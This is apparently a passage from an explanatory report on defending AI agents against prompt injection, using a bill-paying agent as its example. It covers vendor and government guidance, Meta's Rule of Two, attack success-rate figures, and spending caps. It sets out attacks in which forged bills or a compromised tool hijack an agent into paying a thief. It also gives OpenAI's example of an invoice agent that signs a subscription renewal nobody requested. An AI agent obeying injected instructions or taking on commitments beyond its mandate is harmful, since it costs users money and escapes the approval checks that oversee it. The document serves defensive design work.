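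OpenAI trains the agent against the new attacks and sends the updated model to users. The company has an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's private reasoning. But it gave no success rates for before or after the update, and this process can only fix attacks that somebody has found. OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to review their email and do whatever is needed. Users who follow this advice are safer partly because they delegate less.

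Anthropic told NIST that no model will ever be perfectly robust, and that operators should ask how much damage a hijacked agent could do. It divides an agent into four layers: the model, its tools, the software that runs the loop, and the environment that limits what the agent can reach. A model that obeys an injection inside a sealed environment with few tools may do no harm, while the same mistake by an agent with stored passwords could be disastrous. An agent that makes payments may need permission to pay only certain recipients. Anthropic also released its browser agent to about a thousand subscribers first, so that it could improve the safeguards before offering it more widely.

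### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea of limiting damage into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the operator needs some other reliable check.

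The agent needs all three to pay the bill, because it reads a file that a stranger may have written, uses the user's bank account and sends money. An operator could therefore restrict the agent in one of three ways.

| What the agent gives up | What it can still do | Effect on the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Pay bills from authenticated senders the user trusts | The agent never reads either forged bill, unless the attacker controls a trusted sender |
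| Private access | Read the bill and look up the company, without the bank account or private data | Attack A finds nothing to steal and attack B can't move money, but the bill stays unpaid |
| Acting on its own | Prepare a payment for the user to approve | Both attacks need the user's approval, which attack B may well get |

The third option is the most useful, though Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also isn't meant to prevent lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's reply.

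An agent can sometimes change its permissions partway through a session. It might search the web while it has no private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens the company's files. This would suit a user who wants to research a market and then write a private report. It doesn't help with the bill, because the payment comes last and needs an outside connection.

If applied strictly, the rule excludes many tasks people want agents for. An email assistant couldn't read a whole inbox and reply on its own, and a travel-booking agent couldn't search the web and book a hotel with a saved card unless the user confirmed the booking. A coding agent couldn't read reports from strangers and repair a company's live systems overnight. Meta concedes that the rule is a bad fit for some sought-after uses, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

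The Rule of Two is also cruder than the policies that system-level defences enforce. ROPE, for example, lets an agent read strangers' emails, use private data and still pay a saved payee, because it checks where the account number came from. Such a policy might count as the other reliable check that Meta allows. But somebody has to write the policy correctly for each tool, whereas a developer can apply the Rule of Two with a short list of what the agent can reach.

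### Is there an official limit?

CAISI's guidance on testing, first published in January 2025 and updated that December, recommends attacks designed for the particular agent, repeated attempts, and separate results for each harmful action. Its experiments with the UK AI Security Institute support this advice. New attacks, tested on tasks that hadn't been used to develop them, raised the success rate against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. Trying each of the five attacks mentioned earlier 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. That model dates from October 2024 and its successors resist attacks far better, but the advice still applies.

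Neither the guidance nor David C's gives an acceptable success rate. For more general requirements, he refers developers to TS 104 223, a baseline security standard for AI from the European standards body ETSI. Anthropic told NIST that there was no agreed way to measure how much agent security had improved, and no shared baseline for what counts as "secure enough" when an agent has access to a user's accounts.

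That letter answered a public request in January, in which NIST (2026) asked how to measure and improve the security of agents. Respondents widely agreed that security concerns were holding back adoption, and they wanted the government to offer guidance and promote standards (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) called for repeatable ways to measure resistance to prompt injection. NIST also plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and the uses it proposes to cover include single agents and groups of agents.

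Even if officials agreed on an acceptable level of risk, it would mean little without a threat model and a limit on the possible harm. In two hypothetical cases, the same 0.2% risk produced expected losses of $0.002 and $20 per run.

### What to permit and what to withhold

The case for deploying agents despite some successful attacks starts with that fifth of a cent. If attacks are rare and the operator can reverse most of the damage, refusing to use an agent may cost more than the attacks would. People also pay forged invoices, so doing the work without an agent carries risk too. Anthropic adds that if a person has to approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. It prefers that agents show users a plan in advance and pause before actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it for low-stakes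 work.

Government agencies are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one hypothetical example, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent gains all the agent's privileges and approves payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the agencies' advice to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

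The strongest reason to withhold a permission is that operators can control the size of a loss much better than its probability. The success rate of attacks depends on future attackers, and published estimates for a single model range from under 1% to over 60%. But if the bank refuses any payment above $500 to a new account, a thief gets at most $500 per payment, however often attacks on the model succeed. The bank would also need a daily limit, because the thief could repeat the theft.

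OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) builds on the same idea with the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something independent has to approve it. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI would let routine invoices through and require separate approval for any new commitment.

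For the bill task, an operator could let the agent pay known suppliers their usual amounts without asking. A person would check any new or changed account number. The agent would have no permission to raise its own payment limit or add accounts to the approved list, because either would let one successful injection remove the cap on later losses.
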